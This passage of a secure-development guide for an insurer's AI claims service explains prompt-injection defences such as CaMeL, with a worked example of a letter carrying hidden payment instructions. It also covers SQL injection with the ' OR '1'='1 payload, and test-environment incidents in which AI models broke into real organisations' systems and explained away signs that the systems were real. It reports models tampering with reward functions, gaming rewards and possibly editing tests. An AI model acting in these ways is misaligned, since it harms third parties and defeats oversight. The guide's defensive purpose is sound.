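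Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of ordinary code that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or blocks the call. The insurer's policy could require the account to come from the customer's record. The interpreter would then block the third line or ask the handler to confirm it. This check does not depend on a model recognising the letter as hostile.

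### What the separation costs

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks, such as banking and travel bookings, and plants malicious instructions in the data the agent reads. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks. Other teams later tested adapted versions of the software with different models and found a larger drop in task completion.

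Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the 16 ordinary banking tasks with its policy checks off and on, running each task three times per setting with each of two models. Without the checks, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 with the other. With them, it completed 18 with either model. The intervals are wide, about 27 percentage points either way for the 18, but a drop of nearly half with both models is unlikely to be noise.

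The policies added little protection on this benchmark. With checks off, attacks succeeded in five of the 622 attacked runs that finished, and with checks on, none succeeded. Most of the protection came from writing the plan before reading the data. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the plan would never call. The insurer should still use policies, because its main risk is a false value in a payment that the plan does include.

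*SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a rival design, also called SecureClaw, on the wider benchmark. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59, though a few attacks on it succeeded. CaMeL's released code was run through adapters to fit the test, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed.

Tallam and Miller, who work at a security firm, also estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and they expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with inconsistent and duplicated policies. They propose three tiers: a basic check for reading harmless data, a quick confirmation for changes inside the user's own environment, and full checks with stronger approval for anything irreversible, such as a bank transfer. This would suit the insurer, whose model mostly summarises letters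 and occasionally handles money.

### What CaMeL leaves open

Some of the remaining gaps are faults in how CaMeL tracks data. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it in a branch that depends on secret data. Garby and colleagues point out that a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, in which case CaMeL still treats the variable as public. They found another leak in the loop that retries a failed program. The interpreter does not track this loop, so an attacker can learn a secret one bit at a time by observing which attempts the policies block.

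Their successor, an agent called Randori, runs on an interpreter whose security properties they have established with a computer-checked proof. Randori drafts and repairs its program in a simulated world before it touches real data, which removes the leaky retry loop. The program can also explicitly approve a particular use of untrusted data, but must do so before reading any. Randori completed 36 of the 48 ordinary runs with the strongest of three models and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

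Both successful attacks exploited the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file. CaMeL's designers had encountered the same case and excluded it from their threat model. Tracking data cannot solve it, because the user has asked the agent to obey the untrusted text. The insurer should therefore not let anyone instruct the system to "do what the customer's letter asks".

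Other 2026 work extends CaMeL or identifies its limits. Each CaMeL policy applies to one tool call at a time, so rules about a whole task are awkward to state. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the planned program into a diagram of its possible states, then use a model checker to search every path through the diagram before anything runs. The insurer could then require a handler's approval before any payment on every path. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns it and the planning model repairs the program. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

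*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts CaMeL to several cooperating agents and acknowledges "branch steering". If a plan contains one branch for total losses and another for repairs, a false letter can still determine which one runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a screen. Policies can check little there, because a click cannot be interpreted without knowing what is under the pointer.

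Adding more products does not automatically fill these gaps. *CONTINUITY* (2026) gives the example of a system that tracks where data came from but does not control every way it can leave. The insurer's design review should therefore follow each tag from the letter to the payment system and check that no component drops it.

### Whether training can replace design

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in the material they read, and models have quickly become better at it. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. On a system with a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

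The later Claude Opus 5 did much better. According to The Decoder, attacks on it as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection.

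Given these figures, one can argue that trained resistance will eventually be enough. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) predicts that a maximally intelligent model will resist manipulation better than a human agent. Companies already let clerks issue refunds even though fraudsters sometimes deceive them, and do not require proof that a clerk cannot be fooled.

Willison disagrees, arguing that blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security because attackers will look for the 1% that works. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that computer vision researchers have failed for over a decade to make models fully robust to adversarial examples. More training data may not help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may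 contain the same attack many times over.

For payments, the case for design is stronger, though trained resistance is now good enough to be worth paying for. Suppose 300 attackers a year each make 15 attempts on the insurer, and 2% of the attackers succeed once. If each successful attacker gets €4,800, the six successes cost €28,800. With a €500 ceiling on unapproved payments, they cost €3,000. The ceiling would still limit each loss to €500 if the success rate were 20%. The insurer has good reason to fear a rate that high, because the low published rates are for the newest commercial models, while the insurer fine-tuned an open-weight model that attackers can practise on.

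One advantage of training over CaMeL is that a well-trained model, like an alert handler, might flag a letter about a scratched bumper that asks for €4,800. CaMeL's data tracking does not assess whether a letter is suspicious.

Despite its prediction, OpenAI does not rely on training alone. By its analysis, an attacker needs a source, such as a web page that the model reads, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. One attack from 2025, an email disguised as routine office correspondence, worked 50% of the time in testing, and OpenAI notes that filters do not usually catch such messages. The company says that most attacks on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. For the rest, it built Safe Url, which detects when the model is about to send information from a conversation to a third party and then blocks the transfer or asks the user.

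In June 2026 OpenAI also began rolling out Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests. Willison (2026) welcomed it and quoted OpenAI's caveat that injected text can still reach the model and affect its answers. OpenAI has not published how many attacks these measures stop in daily use, so they are better evidence of how a large developer designs its products than of how well the measures work.

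### The same letter in a sound design

Suppose the customer with the scratched bumper sends the same letter to a better-designed service. The model that reads the letter has no tools and cannot open other claims. It fills in a form with fixed fields (type of damage, date, repair cost) and writes a short summary. The white text may well cause it to enter €4,800 and to write that an assessor has approved the claim.

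Ordinary code then finds no approval in the assessors' records, ignores the summary's statement about one, and takes the bank account from the customer's record. It compares the cost with the damage rating and finds that €4,800 is far too high for a scratch. Because the amount exceeds €500, a claims handler has to approve it, and the approval screen shows the original letter with the hidden text made visible. The service also logs the mismatch. David C recommends recording failed tool calls and other suspicious activity, since attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack.

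The attacker can adapt by asking for €490, which might pass. Twenty such letters would bring in €9,800, so the payment system needs a limit per customer as well as per payment. The design also inconveniences honest customers. Someone who writes to say they have changed banks can no longer have the account updated automatically, and has to log in or speak to a handler.

The design review should now produce the formal record that control 8.27 calls for. It would state that the language model may follow instructions in customers' letters, that no available control fully prevents this, and that the remaining harm consists of misleading summaries and small payments up to the customer's limit. The risk owner has to accept this remaining risk in writing. If they will not, the insurer can remove the payment tool and limit the model to summarising.

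## Separating environments and controlling changes to code, data and weights

With the design approved, the insurer's staff need somewhere to build and test the service without touching real claims. Control 8.31 calls for three separate environments: development, where people write code; test, where they try it out; and production, the live service. The separation is meant to protect production and its data from problems in the other two. ISO/IEC 27002 recommends running development and production in different domains, such as separate physical or virtual machines, and testing in production only in circumstances the organisation has defined and approved. No single person should be able to change both development and production without prior review and approval.

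Four related controls govern access, changes, test data and settings. Suppose the insurer wants human assessors to see claims above €4,000 instead of €5,000. Under 8.4, on access to source code, many staff may read the code but only a few may change it, through tools that check their authorisation and log what they do. Under 8.32, on change management, the team works out what else depends on the limit (such as the assessors' workload), gets the change authorised, tells the assessors, tests it, plans how to reverse it and records all these steps. Under 8.33, on test information, the claims used for testing should not expose real customers' details. Control 8.9 covers configuration, meaning the settings of hardware, software and networks. A tool can compare the live settings with the approved ones and find a limit that somebody has changed directly on the server.

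### Test environments with an open connection

In 2026 several AI companies discovered that a test environment was not as separate as they had thought. Before releasing a model, these companies test whether it can break into computer systems, usually by having it attack a fictional company inside an isolated environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 such test runs. In three incidents, models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the environments, supplied by an outside firm called Irregular, were open to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. It had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

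Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. According to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), Meta had one too, and Irregular linked it to the same problem. Google then confirmed three more, Sabin reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards.

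Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that a company name its engineers had invented for one test matched a real web domain. Such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot because the logs were already full of simulated attacks.

In July Anthropic considered its cybersecurity incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It revised that view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which concluded that the models were also misaligned, because they were willing to do harm to complete a task and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The misalignment makes separation more important, since a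 model that behaves this way can turn a small gap in the isolation into a serious incident.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. The company now asks testers to block internet access by default, verify the isolation before every evaluation, state in the prompt what is in scope, and monitor runs live. These measures would not cover every case. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in the tests where it found similar behaviour, and OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw.

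The insurer faces the same danger on a smaller scale when it tests its language model with letters that contain hidden payment requests. If the test environment still has the address and password of the live payment system, a successful attack in the test pays out real money. Before each run, a short script should therefore try to reach the live payment system and an outside website, and cancel the run if either responds.

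### Permissions for the training pipeline

Training needs an environment of its own, and task PO.5.1 of the NIST profile, which has high priority, covers it. Booth and colleagues recommend least privilege for training pipelines and model registries. A model registry is a store that holds each version of a model along with information about it. The insurer can split its monthly retraining into four jobs, each with its own account:

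| Job | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare data | New claim photos and grades | Versioned datasets |
| Train | Training photos and approved code | New weights in the registry |
| Test | New weights and test photos | Test results |
| Release | Approved weights | The live service |

With this split, an intruder who steals the training job's password can corrupt a new model but cannot put it into the live service. The split also prevents the training job from accidentally training on the test photos, because the job cannot read them.

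Passwords often leak through notebooks, the documents in which data scientists keep code together with its output. Someone types the password for the claims database into a notebook to try a query, then shares the notebook with a colleague. Deleting the password later helps little if the code repository keeps every old version. Booth and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring each environment for secrets stored as plain text. It is better for the notebook to request a temporary password each time it runs.

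### Protecting the weights

Booth and colleagues treat weights, pipelines and reward models as forms of code for storage (PS.1.1). They recommend only indirect access to weights, and suggest that organisations consider preventing all human access. With indirect access, a data scientist can start a training job or send the model a photo and see the rating, but cannot open or copy the weights file. In task PS.1.3, they add that organisations should keep weights apart from training data and protect them further in proportion to the risk, for example with encryption, approval by several people or storage on a machine without a network connection.

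Integrity matters more than secrecy for the insurer's language model, because anyone can download the original weights. The fine-tuned version still needs some secrecy, since it may have memorised passages from customers' letters. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping track of models trained on sensitive data and deciding whether to restrict them to people who already have access to that data.

A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and the training adjusts that model's weights to raise the scores. Anyone who alters the reward model changes what every later round of training encourages. Booth and colleagues recommend storing reward models separately from other models and data, so that access to one does not give access to the other. The model being trained may also be a threat. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, and in simulations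 the model would tamper with its own reward function. The insurer has no reward model, but would need one if it began training its language model on handlers' ratings of summaries.

To detect changes to weights, the pipeline can compute a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern method such as SHA-256. To hash a dataset, the preparation job lists every photo's hash, grade and source, then hashes the list. If someone later swaps a photo or changes a grade, the hashes no longer match.

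A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded, so it cannot reveal that a dataset was poisoned before then. The insurer must also prevent people who can change the files from changing the stored hashes. Digital signatures, which also show who released a model, matter most for models from outside the company.

### Production data in the training environment

ISO/IEC recommend against copying sensitive information into development and test environments. Developers can follow this for the web form by testing it with invented claims. But a classifier trained only on invented photos would probably do badly on real ones, which show number plates, house fronts and sometimes faces.

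Read literally, control 8.33 covers only test information, so it applies to the photos the team sets aside for testing and not to those used for training. The training photos are the larger share and should also be protected. Control 8.31 is more helpful because it permits copying sensitive information into development and test systems that have controls equivalent to those in production. The insurer can let staff experiment with a small set of masked photos and keep the full set in a training environment that it guards as closely as the claims database.

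Most of the rules in 8.33 for copies of live data also apply to that environment. The insurer should authorise each copy separately, log it, and remove or mask sensitive details. If the insurer had authorised and logged each monthly copy from the claims database, the copying could hardly have been left out of the threat model. If the team blurs number plates in training photos but not in live claims, every live photo will contain something the classifier wasn't trained on, so the live service should blur them too.

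The deletion rule suits training data poorly. ISO/IEC recommend deleting the copy as soon as testing ends, whereas Booth and colleagues suggest keeping training data securely for future reference. Without the old data, the insurer could not investigate a backdoor or repeat a training run. It should keep the data for a fixed period, record the reason, and check that privacy law allows this.

### Retraining without a change to the code

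Software teams usually build the approval step into the code repository. A developer proposes a change, and a colleague reviews the lines that differ and approves or rejects the change. Retraining a model each month changes no lines of code, so nobody receives a request to approve it.

Control 8.32 also covers new weights, so the insurer has to move the approval step, ideally to between the registry and the live service. The live service should load only weights files whose hashes appear in an approved change record. Under 8.9, the insurer can also treat the hash as a setting and regularly compare the weights in use with the approved ones. The language model's standing instructions need the same controls, since adding a sentence to them can change the model's behaviour as much as new code can.

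### Why the same training run can give different weights

With ordinary software, a suspicious reviewer can often rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result with the released file. This is harder with a model. Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the photos. Reusing the same seed, the number from which a program generates its random numbers, makes these choices repeatable, but a second source of variation remains.

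Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the order of an addition can matter. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into many parts, works on them in parallel and combines the results. With some operations, the order depends on which part finishes first. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) cites measurements in which two such operations varied by at most about 0.000005 between runs. Training can magnify tiny differences because each step starts from the result of the last one:

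θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · gₜ

Here θₜ stands for the weights at step t, η for the step size and gₜ for the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The GPU calculates gₜ by adding many numbers. A rounding difference in gₜ changes the next weights, which change the next gradient, and so on for thousands of steps. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit in the initial weights led to vastly different final models.

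Many software libraries have a deterministic mode that fixes the order of operations. This makes a run repeatable on the same GPU, but *OPEN-1B* (2026) points out that results can still differ on another GPU model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) says that a new version of the library can also change the results. However, it cites a team that exactly reproduced seven models, and it reports an argument from the US Software Engineering Institute that people often overstate the problem.

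Making runs exactly repeatable can slow them down. *Kernel Contracts* cites a slowdown of up to 37.9% in one part of the gradient calculation for language models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) gives an overhead of about 20% for matrix multiplication when a model is in use, and reports that the developers of the large language model DeepSeek-V4 made its entire training system deterministic. The insurer's classifier is far smaller, so a slower monthly run is probably acceptable. Deterministic training lets an auditor repeat the run on the same type of machine and compare hashes. Without it, a mismatch would prove little, because either rounding or tampering could have caused it.

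### A change record for the monthly retraining

The record below uses invented figures and shortened hashes.

| Field | Entry for November |
|---|---|
| Reason | Scheduled monthly retraining |
| Data version | photos-2026-11; 203,418 photos, of which 4,112 are new; list hash 8c1f… |
| Code commit (the exact version of the scripts) | 4e7a92d; unchanged since September |
| Seed | 20261101 |
| Machine and libraries | GPU model, driver and library versions; deterministic mode on |
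| Weights hash | b03d… |
| Test results | Agrees with assessors on 91.4% of test photos (minimum 90%); attacks raised the rating on 3.8% of photos (maximum 5%) |
| Ratings that differ from October's model | 2.1% of a fixed set of 5,000 photos |
| Approvers | Head of claims and a security engineer; neither started the run |
| Release plan | 5% of claims for one week, then all |
| Rollback version | October weights, hash 71ce… |

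The pipeline should fill in everything except the reason, the approvers and the release plan, because people make typing errors and an intruder would enter false values. The approvers have no changed lines of code to read, so they depend on the comparison with October. If the new model rates 2.1% of the fixed photos differently, they can look at those 105 photos and check whether the changes make sense. A cluster of cars with the same sticker would be a reason to stop. The team's acceptance procedure determines which tests it must repeat each month.

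To be able to roll back, the insurer must keep October's weights file, since retraining on October's data might not give the same model. Anthropic rolled back a model in February after noticing that the model was learning to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the weights.

In April Anthropic also imposed a freeze of about a month on all changes to its production training environments, the practice tasks on which its models earn rewards. It had been producing new environments faster than it could check them, and misconfigurations had caused some runs to train on material the company meant to exclude. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated them only after repairs. Some flawed environments still stayed in use too long because human reviewers had dismissed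 automated warnings as false positives. The insurer's approvers could make the same mistake with an odd test result, so the change record should include the reason for dismissing any warning.

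## Writing and reviewing code

ISO/IEC 27002 begins control 8.28, on secure coding, with governance. It recommends that an organisation set a minimum baseline for secure code, apply it everywhere, and extend it to components from outside. The insurer's baseline could be a single page that bans passwords in code and database commands built from customers' text, and requires a second person to approve every change. The rest of the control covers planning, then coding, then review and maintenance.

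### Before coding

At the planning stage, developers need a coding standard for each language, a list of the mistakes that have caused vulnerabilities before, and up-to-date tools. ISO/IEC 27002 also recommends setting up the editor to help enforce secure code. Fixing an unsafe database command when the editor underlines it takes much less work than fixing it after a reviewer finds it a week later.

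The main choice is often the programming language. C and C++ allow buffer overflows like the one the Code Red worm exploited, while memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and Python normally prevent them. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft update of the general guide behind the AI profile, suggests adopting languages that eliminate whole classes of vulnerabilities. It also lists ways to harden programs through the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program. Developers can treat compiler warnings as errors, or have the compiler randomise the program's memory layout so that an attacker cannot easily predict it.

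Hardening leaves the bugs in place, but a rewrite takes time and can introduce new ones. The insurer's web form is in Python, so the insurer faces this choice only for a small C program that shrinks customers' photos. That program is short and opens files from strangers, so a rewrite is worth the effort. For a large, old claims system that takes little outside input, the insurer might sensibly start with hardening. Neither option prevents SQL injection flaws, which are just as easy to introduce in a memory-safe language.

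This stage leaves behind the coding standard, training records, tool settings and a note explaining the choice of language.

### A database query, from flaw to test

ISO/IEC 27002 recommends coding techniques such as pair programming, peer review and test-driven development, in which developers write tests before code. It also recommends prohibiting hard-coded passwords, unapproved code samples and unauthenticated web services.

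Suppose a developer adds a page on which customers can search their own claims by number plate:

```python
1  @app.get("/claims")
2  def search_claims():
3      plate = request.args["plate"]
4      owner = session["customer_id"]
5      sql = f"SELECT number, status FROM claims WHERE customer_id = {owner} AND plate = '{plate}'"
6      return jsonify(db.execute(sql).fetchall())
```

The developer has remembered to restrict the search to the customer's own claims. But if customer 17 enters the familiar `' OR '1'='1` as the plate, the condition becomes:

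```
customer_id = 17 AND plate = '' OR '1'='1'
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the ownership check does not help, and the page lists every customer's claims.

Static analysis (SAST) searches source code for security flaws without running it. Many tools track data from outside as it moves through the program and report any path that reaches a dangerous operation without a safeguard. A report on this code might read:

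```
claims.py, line 6: SQL injection (CWE-89), high severity
  line 3   untrusted value enters       request.args["plate"]
  line 5   value joined into command    sql
  line 6   command runs                 db.execute(sql)
```

CWE-89 is the entry for SQL injection in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The developer replaces the last two lines with a parameterised query:

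```python
    sql = "SELECT number, status FROM claims WHERE customer_id = ? AND plate = ?"
    return jsonify(db.execute(sql, (owner, plate)).fetchall())
```

A placeholder can stand only for a value, so if customers could also choose which column to sort their claims by, the code would have to pick the column name from a fixed list.

Finally, the developer adds a test that runs at every later change:

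```python
def test_search_shows_only_own_claims(client):
    # Anna owns claim 1001 and Ben owns claim 1002
    log_in(client, "anna")
    normal = client.get("/claims", query_string={"plate": "AB 123"})
    attack = client.get("/claims", query_string={"plate": "' OR '1'='1"})
    assert normal.json == [[1001, "open"]]
    assert attack.json == []
```

The test includes an ordinary search because a broken page that never found anything would otherwise pass. The developer should also run the test on the old code and check that it fails. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to attacks that a language model writes for testing software, keeping only those that succeed against a vulnerable version of a program and fail against a repaired one.

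### What static analysis misses

If the developer had used placeholders from the start but forgotten `customer_id = ?`, any customer could look up a stranger's plate. A general-purpose tool would probably report nothing, because the query is well formed and the tool has no rule that customers should see only their own claims. A colleague who knows the business might notice the missing condition.

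In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which detection rates varied widely between languages, frameworks and kinds of flaw, and some kinds went entirely undetected. They acknowledge that static analysis can consider every path through a program, while a test covers only the paths it runs. The insurer needs both static analysis and tests. The test above tries a single attack string, so a developer could go back to joining text, filter out that string and still pass. Static analysis would probably catch that change.

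Scanning tools also raise false alarms. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched code for risky patterns. One pattern, meant to detect unsafe file paths, also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it. If every warning blocks a change, developers soon learn to silence warnings without reading them. The insurer therefore has to choose which findings block a change. It could start with high-severity findings in new code and queue the rest. NIST recommends that a person review what the tool reports. The evidence from this stage consists of the reports, the decisions on them, the reviewers' comments and the tests.

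### Review and maintenance

ISO/IEC 27002 recommends that, before release, the team check which parts of the program an attacker can reach and document that it has dealt with the most common programming errors. Once the code is live, the organisation should package updates securely, log errors and suspected attacks, and review the logs regularly to see whether the code needs changing.

If the logs show quotation marks arriving in several search fields, the team can inspect each query or route all database access through one function that accepts only fixed commands with placeholders. The second option takes longer but also protects future queries. The record should include the notes on the logs, the resulting change and the root cause.

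### Reviewing a training script

Review finds the same kinds of flaw in code that trains a model. Here is part of a training script for the damage classifier, which uses grades from 0 to 4:

```python
store = connect("photo-store", user="trainer", password="Winter2026!")
for row in store.grades("photos-2026-11"):
    photo = Image.open("/data/photos/" + row["file"])
    target = np.eye(5)[int(row["grade"])]
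    examples.append((photo, target))
train(model, examples)
```

The password in the first line breaks an explicit rule of 8.28. The team must delete it from the code and also change it, as with a password left in a notebook.

The third line uses the file name without checking it. A name such as `../scans/passport.jpg` points outside the photo folder, so the script would train the classifier on a scan of somebody's passport.

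The error in the fourth line is easier to miss. The line turns each grade into a row of a five-row table, with grade 0 first and grade 4 last. If assessors enter -1 when a photo is too blurred to grade, the script silently labels that photo as the worst possible damage, because position -1 in Python means the last item. A security scanner would probably not report this, since nothing in the line looks like an attack.

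The corrected version gets a temporary password from a separate service and checks both values:

```python
store = connect("photo-store", user="trainer", password=temporary_password())
folder = Path("/data/photos").resolve()
for row in store.grades("photos-2026-11"):
    path = (folder / row["file"]).resolve()
    grade = int(row["grade"])
    if not path.is_relative_to(folder) or grade not in range(5):
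        raise ValueError(f"invalid training row: {row}")
    examples.append((Image.open(path), np.eye(5)[grade]))
train(model, examples)
```

The script stops at an invalid row, so somebody has to find out where the row came from. The job that prepares the data should leave out ungraded photos before this point.

The NIST profile for AI models extends this work in two places. In task PW.5.1, which has high priority, Booth and colleagues recommend logging, analysing and validating all model inputs and outputs, including prompts, and cleaning or dropping any that fail. They also recommend encoding them so that they can't run as code, which is another reason to display the language model's summaries as plain text. Practice PW.7, on reviewing human-readable code, extends an organisation's review policy to the code for its models.

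### Where code review stops

Under PW.7, Booth and colleagues also recommend scanning all models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors. This extends the practice beyond its subject, human-readable code, to model weights, which people cannot read. A scan can find malicious code hidden in a model file, but a learned backdoor is spread across the weights and isn't contained in any particular line of code.

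A backdoor like the one with the sticker could get past even the corrected script. If someone sends in photos of forty badly damaged cars, all with the sticker on the door, the script accepts them because the file names are valid and the assessors have correctly given every car the highest grade. Reviewing the code would not reveal the attack, since the script itself has no fault.

Reviewers can still confirm that the script used the dataset named in the change record, rejected invalid rows and saved the weights only to the model registry. Determining whether the weights are safe requires examining the training data and testing the finished model.

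### How secure is code written by AI?

AI now writes most new code at some leading companies. Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to the company's stock market prospectus. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much per day as in 2024, although Anthropic does not define a contribution. The NIST profile does not distinguish between human-written and AI-written code, because Booth and colleagues assume that all source code needs evaluating before use. This rule is sensible, but it does not specify who should evaluate so much code.

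In early tests, language models often wrote insecure code. BaxBench has 392 tasks, in each of which a model writes the server side of one of 28 web applications in one of 14 programming frameworks. Vero and colleagues first tested whether each program worked and then attacked it with exploits written by experts. They could break into about half of the working programs from each of 11 models. The best model produced a working program that withstood the attacks in only 35% of tasks. The sharе of programs that are actually secure may be lower, because the prepared attacks can miss vulnerabilities.

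By late 2025 the best score on those tasks had risen to 60%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Von Arx and colleagues then built 40 new scenarios, on which the same model wrote working programs 83% of the time but secure ones only 36% of the time. More than half of its working programs were therefore exploitable. Many of the new scenarios were larger than the original tasks, and the new attacks are more thorough. When the researchers ran attacks from the same generator on programs for the original tasks, those attacks flagged more than twice as many programs as the experts' attacks had.

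*Broken by Default* (2026) used formal verification, which applies mathematical proof to programs, on code from seven models. With 500 prompts per model, it found vulnerabilities in 48.4% to 62.4% of the outputs, most often in integer arithmetic. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results don't reliably indicate how the strongest current models perform.

Newer models still copy flaws from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed a security-critical passage from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to rewrite it. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Across five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of secure solutions averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar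 code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

The effect was much smaller in a second experiment, in which three agents wrote new web applications next to existing ones that they did not need to read. The share of correct and secure programs fell by 3.4 points on average when the existing applications were insecure and rose by 4.4 when they were secure. The 35-point gap therefore applies to tasks in which the agent has to work from similar code, and Sun and colleagues deliberately selected tasks of this kind. Adding a search page to the insurer's web form would be such a task. If the old plate search still joins text into its query, an agent may well follow the same pattern.

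Security instructions help somewhat. In the C and C++ projects, warning agents about bugs or security narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points, while asking them to follow the existing style widened it to between 39 and 55. Specific requirements may work better than general warnings. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a model given security requirements with its BaxBench tasks wrote 27 working programs, of which 23 withstood the attacks. Without the requirements, it wrote 26 working programs, of which 17 withstood the attacks. Two further runs with an agent also showed improvements, but the numbers are small. The insurer already has a list of security requirements from the planning stage and can give it to the agent.

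These experiments did not give people the same tasks, so they do not show that AI writes worse code than people. Kraishan compared AI agents with people in public projects, using 37,623 pull requests (proposed code changes) from December 2024 to July 2025. In the 8,933 that Kraishan could scan, 2.9% of the agents' changes contained a risky pattern, compared with 4.6% of the human ones. Agents left passwords in code less than half as often as people did. The agents' rates of risky patterns ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, whose changes were also far larger. A risky pattern is not necessarily a vulnerability, and the scan would miss a forgotten ownership check. Agents may also have received easier work. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that code is safer because a person wrote it.

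### Can review keep pace?

Human review alone almost certainly cannot keep up with a 45-fold increase in code. If a colleague needed half an hour to review one engineer's daily output in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much would take more than 22 hours. Kraishan thinks human attention is becoming the bottleneck, and found that Claude Code's large pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review.

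AI can also review code. Sun and colleagues asked three agents to check C and C++ code that the agents had just written with a known flaw, and they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Models can also write security tests cheaply. Von Arx and colleagues spent less than $4 on each new scenario, and a person needed about 15 minutes to check it, compared with three hours to build one by hand.

However, the agents rarely mentioned the flaws unless someone asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the flaw in 11.8% of its final messages on vulnerable code, and three of the five agents never did. Review therefore has to be a separate step. The 69.9% figure comes only from code known to be flawed, so it does not show how often the agents would raise false alarms about sound code.

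A catch rate of 70% is also too low for such an increase in volume. If flaws grow in proportion to code, 45 times as much code has 45 times as many flaws, and a review that catches 70% of them leaves 13.5 times as many as the 2024 code had before review. Getting back to the 2024 number would take a catch rate of about 98%. Two independent reviewers who each caught 70% would together catch 91%, but two similar models probably overlook many of the same flaws. Static analysis and tests add more than a second similar model because they miss different flaws.

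The insurer should therefore require AI review but not rely on it alone. Booth and colleagues suggest requiring human approval for security checks above a risk threshold. In the claims service, this would cover changes to logins, claim ownership, payment limits and the release of new weights. A person should also approve any change to the tests that protect these parts, because an agent that can edit a test can make its own flawed code pass.

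## Using third-party libraries, models and datasets

The insurer wrote only a small part of the software in its claims service. The rest is Python packages, their dependencies and the open-weight language model. In control 8.28, ISO/IEC 27002 recommends keeping an inventory of external libraries and their versions, updating the libraries regularly, and choosing well-vetted components, particularly for logins and encryption. The organisation should also consider each component's licence, security and history, take software only from proven, reputable sources, and check that it will remain available for long enough.

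A shorter list covers packages that an organisation modifies. The change might weaken built-in protections, and the organisation may become responsible for future maintenance. The insurer is in this position because it fine-tuned the weights of its language model. If the developer publishes a safer version, the insurer has to repeat the fine-tuning and the tests before using it.

### Suppliers with and without a contract

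Control 8.30 applies when another firm does the development. If the insurer hires a supplier to build its next damage classifier, the insurer should share its threat model, write requirements for secure design, coding and testing into the contract, and reserve the right to audit the work. The supplier should provide evidence that it has tested for known vulnerabilities and malicious content. ISO/IEC 27002 also suggests an escrow agreement, under which a third party holds the source code in case the supplier goes out of business. The escrow should include the training data and the weights, because the insurer could not rebuild a classifier from source code alone.

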